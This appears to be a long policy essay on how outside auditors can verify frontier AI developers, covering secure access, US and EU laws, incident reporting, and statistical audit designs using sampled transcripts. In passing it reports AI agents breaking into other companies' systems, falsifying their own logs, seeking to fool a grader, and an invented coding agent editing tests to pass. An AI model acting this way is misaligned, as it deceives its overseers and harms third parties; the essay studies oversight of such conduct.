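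The model was small and cheap, and it ran on a single chip. OpenMined, which made the software for the test, and its partners next want to try the clusters of chips that much larger models would need. Still, the test was a big advance on a 2024 demonstration, which used GPT-2, a model from 2019, in place of a frontier model and five rows of data in place of a confidential test.

Google and AVERI published the method but no safety score for Gemini. The public learned that an evaluator can test a closed model without revealing its questions, but not how often the model gave harmful answers. Publishing a score would not have revealed the weights or the questions. Secure access lets an auditor see more, but the auditor also needs an agreement to publish the findings if the public is to learn from them.

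### Leaks, costs and a shortage of auditors

Developers worry that access will lead to leaks. Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers have worked out details of a model's hidden structure from its probabilities alone. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after it should have ended.

Attackers target evaluators, including METR. In one of two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models. In the other, they systematically probed its public systems. METR says in its *Updates* that it believes they got no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes outside security advice, testing at least once a year and periodic checks of who has access to what.

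These risks are a better reason to control how auditors work than to refuse them access. An auditor can examine activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can also issue accounts that expire, log everything the auditor opens, and allow only part of the team to view the most sensitive material on site. Apollo suggests limiting how much text can leave the developer's machines, which would let an auditor read reasoning in bulk without copying enough of it to train a rival model. None of these measures stops an auditor from remembering a trade secret, so contracts and rules about working for competitors will still matter.

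The second objection is that giving auditors access takes too much work. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. In a discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone with inside knowledge explained that it had been hard to keep the model running for METR while the company was overhauling its systems, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. A permanent contact and standard terms, which Charnock and colleagues recommend, would address much of this. Another suggestion in that discussion was to give at least one person at METR access to any model that ten people at a company can use. This would take less work than building a separate system for each audit, since the company would already be running the model for its own staff.

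Computing is unlikely to be the main expense of secure testing. The technical report on the Gemini test puts the extra computing at under 5%, based on measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia, and says most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review. Later tests could reuse some of that work. Apollo expects that its reviews of training wouldn't delay a release, because they would run alongside the training.

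The shortage of qualified auditors is the hardest problem to solve. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Stricter independence rules could worsen the shortage. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wants to exclude firms that do other significant business with the company they assess. That could rule out Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the two have run a joint business group since December 2025.

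In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, but he would still rather have the arrangement than not.

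Six people can't vouch for a whole company, as Krell says, but they can investigate a few questions thoroughly. If they choose those questions themselves, the company's staff can't know which parts of their work will go unexamined. AI can help with the reading, though the Hugging Face investigators found that it made mistakes they caught only later. Brundage and colleagues propose that smaller auditors pool their expertise in consortia and that an accreditation programme certify specialists. They also want a body that could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors, so that rapid growth in auditing doesn't simply produce more bad audits.

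Companies could ease the shortage by giving many more outsiders the cheaper kinds of access. In Goyal and colleagues' fairness audit, a large probe with plenty of queries did well without access to the model's internals. University researchers could do similar work on released models if companies gave them enough free queries and computing power. The few auditors with access to a company's offices could then concentrate on its training records, internal logs and staff.

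## What do laws and proposed laws require?

Auditors mostly get access through agreements that a developer can choose not to renew. Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and that requirement doesn't begin until January 2028.

### Who audits, who publishes and who redacts

California's SB 53 was the first state law on frontier AI. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, which is its written procedure for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and stating how far outside evaluators were involved, though it need not have used any.

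New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act closely resemble SB 53, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), except that Illinois also requires a yearly audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires one audit too, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no requirement similar to Illinois's in New York or California law.

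In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they work. Under AB 1405, from 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. They can't review their own earlier work, and they can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a state credential as an "independent verification organization". If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

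The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report serious incidents (Aletihad, 2026). Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to test their models themselves and to have independent outsiders evaluate them. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They also send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model.

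The most ambitious proposal is a bipartisan bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need continuing assessment by an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

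Six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

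| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Must an outsider audit? | Who picks the auditor? | What must the developer publish? | Who may redact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No audit | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | Developer, giving reasons |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; state still setting up the system | No | Developer, if it wants an audit | No audit report | Not applicable |
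| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | No | No audit | Much the same as SB 53 | Developer |
| Illinois act | Signed; audits start January 2028 | Yes, yearly | Developer | Much the same as SB 53, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Developer, giving reasons |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; optional way to comply with a binding law | Usually | Developer | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Developer |
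| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Bill in committee | Yes, yearly | Developer | Framework, model reports, and a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Developer, giving reasons |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Bill in committee | Yes, with a report at least every six months | Developer, from a licensed group | All of the above, plus a summary and redacted copy of each assessment | Developer, but officials can review the cuts |
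| White House accord | Signed; unenforceable | Promised | Developer | Nothing | Not applicable |

The developer picks the auditor under every rule that involves one. None uses the random assignment or central payment that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act forbid the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbid the developer from tying payment to the result, but the auditor still wants to be hired again.

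The audits also differ in what they test. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, mainly by publishing a safety framework and following it. The auditor can truthfully report full compliance even if the framework is weak. The FRONTIER Act has the same kind of audit for large developers, but a licensed auditor of a very large developer would also have to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models the company uses only internally.

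### Who controls the auditor's report

The Illinois law requires a developer to give its auditor access to all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

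The developer summarises an audit of itself. Readers can compare the summary with the redacted report, which is better than having only one of them. But the developer also makes and explains the redactions. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR stated whether the removed text mattered to its conclusions, but the law doesn't require auditors to do this.

It is less clear how much of the audit Illinois officials will see. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that they will get all of it. The engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature, gives them a redacted copy and applies the same redactions if they ask for access (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). But it exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials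 to obtain some.

The FRONTIER Act would require licensed auditors to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't read a finished draft before officials did and ask for softer wording. The report would have to describe any important limits on the auditor's access. A senior official of the auditing organisation would have to certify that the report left out nothing material.

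The developer would still redact the public version, but federal officials could read the original. If they or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. A developer that published an improperly redacted report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. No other rule in the table assigns an outsider to check redactions.

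However, the bill would let a developer make redactions to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", as well as trade secrets and security. These mechanisms include the monitoring and safeguards that the auditor was hired to assess, so the developer could argue for removing much of the evidence behind an unfavorable finding. The bill allows only cuts that are "reasonably necessary", so the public report's value would depend on how strictly officials applied that standard.

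### Why the Hugging Face attack triggered no report

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Goyal and colleagues write that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger this duty. The law has four definitions of such an incident:

| Definition in SB 53 | The attack of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, causing death or bodily injury | No known injury |
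| A catastrophic risk leads to harm | The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there was no known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

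The first three are easy to rule out. The fourth is harder because the agents falsified some of their own records and spent days looking for ways to fool a grader. The law excludes only deception in a test designed to elicit it, which is a narrower exclusion than Goyal and colleagues suggest when they summarise the law as covering behavior outside an evaluation. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, and nobody at OpenAI had planned for agents to falsify their logs.

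OpenAI could reasonably reply that small experiments in falsifying test records do not demonstrate a greater risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. People who worry about models escaping oversight might well disagree. The developer is the first to decide whether its own incident qualifies. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but only if they know about them.

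A mandatory report would have given the public little information in this case. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and told the public on July 21, while a report would not have been due until August 4. The report would have contained the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. The reporting duty would matter much more for an incident that a company wanted to keep quiet.

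Illinois shortens the deadline to 72 hours but uses the same four definitions, so the attack would probably not have qualified there either. The FRONTIER Act removes the conditions about injury, so "loss of control of such model" would qualify on its own. The Act doesn't define loss of control, but the attack would be an obvious candidate.

Under the broader definition, someone outside OpenAI might have caught the problem before Hugging Face did. If the agents' takeover of OpenAI's software service, which staff discovered on July 5, counted as loss of control, the company would have had to tell the Commerce Department by July 8, three days before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The department might not have acted in time, but OpenAI would have had to describe the incident to an outsider just after it resumed the hacking tests, and someone might have asked about the message board.

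California may also widen its definition. In an executive order on September 18, Newsom asked experts to consider including loss-of-control incidents such as this attack, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The resulting recommendations of November 18, which are not yet law, propose more incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and release, and state power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)).

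### Must anyone publish the outputs themselves?

None of these rules requires a developer to publish any transcripts. The American laws and the FRONTIER Act require frameworks, summaries, results and descriptions. SB 53 encourages developers to disclose more than it requires but doesn't penalise those that don't.

In the invented case, the developer of the coding agent might not have to mention the 140 edited tests. SB 53's public reports cover assessments of catastrophic risk, and a company could decide that cheating on a programming test is unrelated. The developer also has to publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so no public report on it would have been required.

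Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require machine-readable summaries to make developers' claims easier to verify. Software could collect the results from many reports and detect, for example, that one company had left out a test that all the others ran. But nobody could use these summaries to check whether a run had been scored correctly.

The EU code comes closest to requiring raw outputs. With each model report, a developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any other transcripts relevant to understanding the risk, so that someone else can interpret the results. The samples go to the AI Office, though, and the developer can leave them out of its published summary.

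Five samples can also easily miss a rare problem. If the invented developer drew five of its 10,000 runs at random, there would be about a 93% chance that none showed the agent editing a test. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and a sceptical official should. Still, the developer doesn't get to choose the transcripts, and even five random ones can expose a badly designed test or a model that refuses every question.

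The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in a model's transparency report about any subject the report has to cover. A company could therefore break the law by filling its report with authentic transcripts chosen to mislead, which a simple ban on false statements might not cover. A violation would be difficult to prove, since the government would have to show that the company knew the impression was false, and there is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule also wouldn't apply to transcripts in a blog post.

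### What governments see and the public doesn't

Regulators would often receive much more than the public:

| Rule | What the government gets | What the public gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yearly anonymised totals of incidents, from January 2027 |
| Illinois act | The same, plus audit reports | The redacted audits; anonymised totals of incidents, from January 2029 |
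| EU Code of Practice | Full model reports with samples of outputs | Summaries, where needed |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports; unredacted assessments and supporting material on request | Redacted assessments; anonymised totals of incidents, from January 2028 |
| Federal review before release | Early access to models | No published rules |

There are good reasons for this difference. A company may write more frankly about a weakness in its safeguards if attackers and competitors can't read the report. Officials can also compare confidential reports from several companies and notice a fault that appears in all of them. The anonymised totals are much less useful to everyone else. If California's first report gave a total of four incidents, readers wouldn't know whether one company had all of them.

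Confidential reporting also requires the public to trust the government instead of the company. People have to assume that officials read the reports, understand them and act on them. Under SB 53, the quarterly summaries of internal risks could contain serious warnings, and the public couldn't tell whether anyone had acted on them.

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's CAISI test their models before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies in general for early access to their models. The voluntary review period was 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

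The administration then wrote a framework for these reviews and briefed a few invited companies on it, but told them it would not release the text, according to Semafor. Companies that hadn't been invited worried that they knew too little to decide whether to take part. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

People who usually disagree about AI regulation objected to this. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, urged Trump to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

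The objectors are right about the rules. It is hard to see how security could justify withholding every rule about who gets tested, how long testing takes and what happens if a model does badly, even if it could justify withholding a test that shows how to attack a power station. Without those rules, the public learns almost nothing from a statement that a model has been through federal review. Experts might have spent a month trying to make the model misbehave, or they might have received access and had no time to use it.

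### Should audits be compulsory?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argue for compulsory audits in a Fortune opinion piece, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They argue that the public knew about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. The two also compare AI developers with aircraft makers, drug companies and public companies, none of which can simply approve their own work. They support the FRONTIER Act partly because it would create a market for auditors. Engineers could then build careers in verification outside the AI companies, and insurers could use the auditors' findings to price AI risks.

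A company expecting an auditor has more reason to keep good records and search them properly. This is a better argument than the one about disclosure. The disclosure argument is strongest for Anthropic, whose models broke into other companies' systems months before anyone noticed. It is weaker for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in at its own systems. An auditor who arrives every six months also might not have found these incidents, since even Anthropic's own first search missed one.

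Hadfield later served on the expert group that advised California on its November recommendations, so this argument has already reached at least one government.

OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois law and both of California's laws on auditors, arguing that more capable systems need new standards, according to MLex (2026). Their support undercuts the claim that audits would be unworkable for the companies concerned. But these laws let developers choose their auditors and redact the reports, and California's don't require an audit. Supporting them is therefore weak evidence that either company would accept an auditor it didn't choose, or one that could publish without its approval.

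TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois audits because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic who complained of the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft of the federal bill. Meeting several sets of rules at once also adds costs. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* describes an emerging patchwork of state laws and notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers.

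Differences between state laws are a smaller problem for audits than for other duties because only one state requires audits. Illinois would also accept compliance with federal standards that are at least as strict as its own. SB 813 lets auditors reuse earlier work that meets similar requirements.

TechNet's objection is more serious, though it applies less to the Illinois law than to the FRONTIER Act. Whether a company followed its own written procedures is often a fairly factual question. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor would have to decide whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. There is no agreed method for weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Financial auditors, by contrast, can check a company's accounts against detailed standards.

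The bill would protect auditors who get this judgement wrong. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed auditor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would risk auditing a model that might cause a billion dollars in damage. But fear of lawsuits helps keep other auditors careful, and the bill would remove most of that fear for licensed auditors.

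Instead, the government could revoke the auditor's licence. It would have to do so if a model the auditor had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Auditors would then have a strong reason to write down every doubt. Their reports might become long and defensive, making important warnings hard to find, but the public would still be more likely to see those warnings than when an auditor depends on the developer's goodwill.

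## Can the two channels be combined so that each corrects the other?

A public audit could use random transcripts as the EU code does, but with a much larger sample that anyone can read. For the invented developer with 10,000 runs of its coding agent, a combined design might work like this:

1. Before the audit, the developer publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of all 10,000 transcripts.
2. The auditor draws 600 of them at random and reads them, along with anything else it wants to examine.
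3. The auditor publishes those 600 transcripts together with its summary.
4. The developer can withhold transcripts or passages, but the auditor publishes a count of them with the reason for each.
5. If the auditor and the developer disagree about a redaction, a neutral reviewer decides.
6. Vetted researchers can read the withheld material and the other 9,400 transcripts under confidentiality rules.

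Researchers have proposed or tried most of these parts separately, so there is some evidence about what each could do.

### Fixing the record before the audit

Without the first step, the developer could quietly remove embarrassing transcripts after the auditor asked for them. A fingerprint makes such removals detectable. The fingerprint relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly make a second file that produces the same string.

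*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a paper about pricing training data, explains how to fingerprint a collection. The developer hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left. Changing any transcript would change that final hash, but nobody can read the transcripts from it. With 10,000 transcripts, this takes 14 rounds, and the developer can later prove that a particular transcript was in the collection by revealing about 14 of the other hashes.

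The order of the steps matters. In *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking whether a company trained a model as agreed, the company must post its fingerprints before anyone selects the parts to check, and it can't predict the selection. An audit of transcripts could work the same way. To show that the auditor didn't bias the selection either, the two sides could agree beforehand on a formula that turns the next public lottery result into 600 transcript numbers.

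A fingerprint can't repair a record that was false when the agent or the developer made it. If OpenAI had fingerprinted the Hugging Face attackers' transcripts at the end of each run, the fingerprints would have preserved the false entries. A fingerprint also doesn't show that the collection is complete, because the developer could run the whole test three times and fingerprint only the batch that looked best.

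Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the problem of completeness with an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's log, whose signatures are all valid, shows three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The accompanying proof compares two possible histories: one in which the agent sent only approved emails, and another in which it also sent an unapproved one and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so nobody can tell from it which history happened, however well it is signed and sealed. A single reliable record of a violation can disprove the claim that an agent always followed a rule, but to support that claim, an auditor needs a record in which any violation would have shown up.

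This also happens with real software. In an experiment reported in *Hearsay* (2026) and cited by Zhao, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the logs that an agent's harness kept about itself. Checking a chain of hashes over those logs revealed none of them, while checking against a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. The outside log listed every request the harness sent to the model and every reply. Giving this log to a reader didn't improve the reader's answers. The researchers instead used software to compare the two records and list whatever appeared in only one.

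Numbering the records is an easier but partial remedy. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes giving each record a sequence number at points that an agent can't avoid, such as calls to the model, so that a missing record leaves a visible gap. If the developer had to number every run when it started, an auditor would notice that run 4,512 was missing. But numbering can't reveal activity on a route that nobody was recording. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log, states that it doesn't try to guarantee completeness.

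An AI developer usually controls both the harness and the computers that run the model, so it could alter both records. Someone else would have to keep the second one, perhaps an auditor already working inside the company. For tests the auditor runs itself, an alternative is secure hardware of the kind AVERI and Google tried. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes publishing the hardware's signed results in a public registry, where users could check that the model they are using is the one the auditor tested. But this would not verify records that the developer made earlier.

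### What 600 clean transcripts prove

Suppose the auditor reads all 600 transcripts and finds no misbehavior. If a share *r* of all the runs contained some, the chance of drawing 600 clean ones would be (1 − *r*)^600. That chance is 5% when *r* is about 0.5%, and lower at any higher rate. So the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.5%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of transcripts gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

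*SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records in a large collection fit a description, uses the same reasoning with a 10% cut-off instead of 5%. For 600 records, this would give an upper limit of about 0.4%. But when the service finds no matches, it never reports an upper limit below 1%, however many records it has read. Such a minimum is sensible for any count that depends on an AI reader, because the calculation assumes the reader detects every case. If the auditor's AI monitor misses half of them, the true upper limit is about 1% instead of 0.5%.

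The invented agent edited tests in 1.4% of its runs, so a sample of 600 runs would contain about eight of the 140 cases. The chance of it containing none is roughly 1 in 6,000. Readers could count the cases themselves, which would make it hard for the developer to present the agent as honest and equally hard for the auditor to play down the problem with a phrase like "occasional test edits".

The sample doesn't correct a badly designed test. If the model behaved well in all 600 runs because it recognised that it was being tested, random selection won't reveal how it behaves elsewhere. The 0.5% limit also applies only to the runs in the collection. Agents may behave very differently the following month if the developer has given them new tools or they have found a way to communicate.

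### Rare disasters

The strongest statistical objection is that the worst events may be far too rare for a random sample to catch. Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven runs, and the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. If those seven were the only ones in a collection of that size, a random sample of 600 would have about a 1 in 115,000 chance of including any of them. An auditor would need to draw more than 160 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

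Even much rarer failures can matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people have agents running continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times.

So the auditor should also search for serious incidents and publish those transcripts separately, labeled as found by searching. Readers could then use the random sample to estimate how common a behavior is, and the search results to see which serious incidents are possible. Without the labels, they would again have to guess how typical the worst transcript was.

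Statistical methods can help a little with what the search misses. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the chance that the next run will contain a *kind* of failure nobody has seen yet. They build on a 1953 method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. The classic estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If six kinds of misconduct had each appeared once in the 600 transcripts, the chance of a new kind in the next run would be about 6/600, or 1%.

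Li and colleagues' version gives an upper limit that stays valid no matter how often the tester checks it. An auditor could therefore keep drawing transcripts until the limit was low enough, rather than settling on 600 in advance. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the limits were tighter than those from the classic method, even when the classic method was not corrected for repeated checking. But someone has to decide which failures count as the same kind, and the method treats all new kinds alike, even though a 0.5% chance of an unknown failure is far more serious if the failure is an attack on another company than if it is a formatting error.

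Testers can also use importance sampling, in which they draw outputs from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then correct for the alteration. If the alteration makes a particular harmful output 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies this method to one prompt at a time, so it can't cover every situation an agent might encounter. An auditor would also need to know how likely the original and altered models each were to produce the output, which requires more access than customers normally get.

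### Publishing the sample

If the auditor publishes only a count, readers still have to trust how it marked the transcripts, and the marking can matter as much as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. If outsiders had the 600 transcripts, they could apply whichever marking rule they preferred.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI testing in general. Testers normally publish a model's average score and discard the details. Jiang and colleagues want them to release each question, the exact test conditions, the model's response and its score, in a standard format. To show that this is feasible, they built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

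Jiang and colleagues examined an old test of deduction in which a model reads, for example, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily is afraid of. They found three groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. The correct answer was always "sheep" in one group and almost always "wolf" in another. Models' scores therefore partly reflected which animals they tended to name, which nobody could have learned from the scores alone.

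Publishing the questions could spoil the test for later models. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter known questions out of their training data, and that testers can hold some questions back, restrict access or delay release. But filtering depends on the developers' honesty, and ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, advises that only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces the risk. The sample of 600 is only 6% of the 10,000 runs, but it would probably include nearly every task if those runs consisted of 100 tasks repeated 100 times each. In that case, the auditor should delay publication until the developer has retired the test, and give the transcripts to vetted researchers in the meantime.

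The other objection is the work involved. Jiang and colleagues point out that the responses already exist, so nobody has to run the model again. That answers the objection well for short questions, but less well for agents, whose transcripts can be very long and can contain passwords or personal data. If a person needed an hour to redact each transcript, the sample would take about 15 weeks of full-time work. A company that spends billions on computing can afford that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to.

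### What twelve missing transcripts can hide

Redaction can undo the benefit of random selection surprisingly quickly. Suppose the developer withholds 12 of the 600 transcripts without explanation, and the other 588 are clean. Up to 2% of the sample may then contain misbehavior. The table gives the worst case, in which every withheld transcript contains some:

| Transcripts withheld | Largest possible share of the sample with misbehavior | Upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence |
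|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 2% | 3.2% |

Twelve missing transcripts make the upper limit more than six times as high. A complete sample of only 100 clean transcripts would give a limit of about 3%, which is lower than the limit from 488 clean transcripts with 12 missing. In the invented case, withholding 12 transcripts would usually be enough for the developer to hide every edited test in the sample.

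Ignoring the gaps and calculating from the other 588 transcripts would be a mistake. SignalCount treats lost records as missing at random, which may be reasonable when a document is just too large for the software, and it gives no estimate if too many are lost. But a developer reads a transcript before withholding it, so these gaps aren't random. Developers should withhold something like a recipe for a biological weapon, so the withheld transcripts may well be the most serious in the sample.

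An auditor's summary can correct the raw outputs here because the auditor has read the 12 withheld transcripts. The auditor can report, for example, that 11 contained customer data and no misbehavior, and one contained instructions for an attack. Without seeing the withheld text, readers can then count one case in the sample of 600, which lowers the upper limit from 3.2% to 0.8%.

The published transcripts in turn let readers check the auditor. If outsiders grade these 588 and keep finding misbehavior that the auditor missed, they have good reason to doubt its account of the 12 withheld transcripts. Agreement on the 588 is weaker evidence that this account is accurate, because the withheld transcripts are likely to be unusual.

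Counting whole transcripts isn't enough, because a developer can also cut passages from the transcripts it releases, such as a crucial sentence of the agent's instructions. For each cut, the auditor should say whether it could change how a reader marks the run. If it could, the auditor should treat the run as withheld. This standard is more demanding than METR's redaction summary statements.

### When they disagree about a redaction

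Publishing a count of redactions, with reasons, discourages lazy redaction, but a developer can call anything a trade secret. An opinion piece in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to leave out when disclosure could cause harm. The public version would still include the auditor's conclusion and the reasons for the redactions, and it would note any disagreement between the auditor and the developer. The developer could correct mistakes but couldn't use a dispute over wording to suppress a finding. The federal FRONTIER Act would give a similar role to the Commerce Department.

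A reviewer would keep the developer from judging material that could embarrass it. But someone has to choose and pay the reviewer, and if the developer does, it regains influence over those judgments. A reviewer with the right technical knowledge may also have worked for one of the few companies involved, or hope to work for one.

The reviewer may also hear about very few disputes. METR admits that in its Frontier Risk Report it had "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, because its work depends on good relations with companies. An auditor in that position will let many doubtful redactions pass. The reviewer could also examine a random sample of the redactions nobody had disputed. If four out of 20 were unjustified, the public would have a rough idea of how many of the others were too, and the auditor wouldn't have had to complain about anyone.

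### What the summary should tell readers about itself

Readers also need to know how the audit was done. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of what auditors should disclose: who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Auditors would also have to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limits.

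They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, by both developers and outsiders, giving 0 to 2 points for each kind of information. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on the limits of the work (1.30) and what the testers had examined (1.25), and very badly on access (0.35) and on how the auditors were chosen and paid (0.15). Seventeen of the 20 had no information on that last subject, and the other three had only a little.

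These scores are old now, and outside auditors have since become much more open about the terms of their work, as Transluce's account of its agreement with OpenAI shows. Audit cards would make such accounts standard. In the invented case, the card would show that the developer had hired biosecurity specialists to audit a coding agent.

The card doesn't improve the audit. Staufer and colleagues scored only how fully a report described the work, so a report could get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed it. Readers also can't tell from the card whether a conclusion is right, so the card should come with the sample.

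*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card with a similar name but a different purpose. It is a short table of test results that the developer writes and displays wherever people get the model. It would help customers compare models but not judge an auditor's independence.

### Who may read the rest

Some material will be too dangerous or private to publish but could still be shared with a smaller audience. The ISED guidance distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need full details of the weaknesses to fix them. An evaluator that can't publish a dataset about weapons should still explain how the dataset was made and checked, and perhaps add harmless invented examples.

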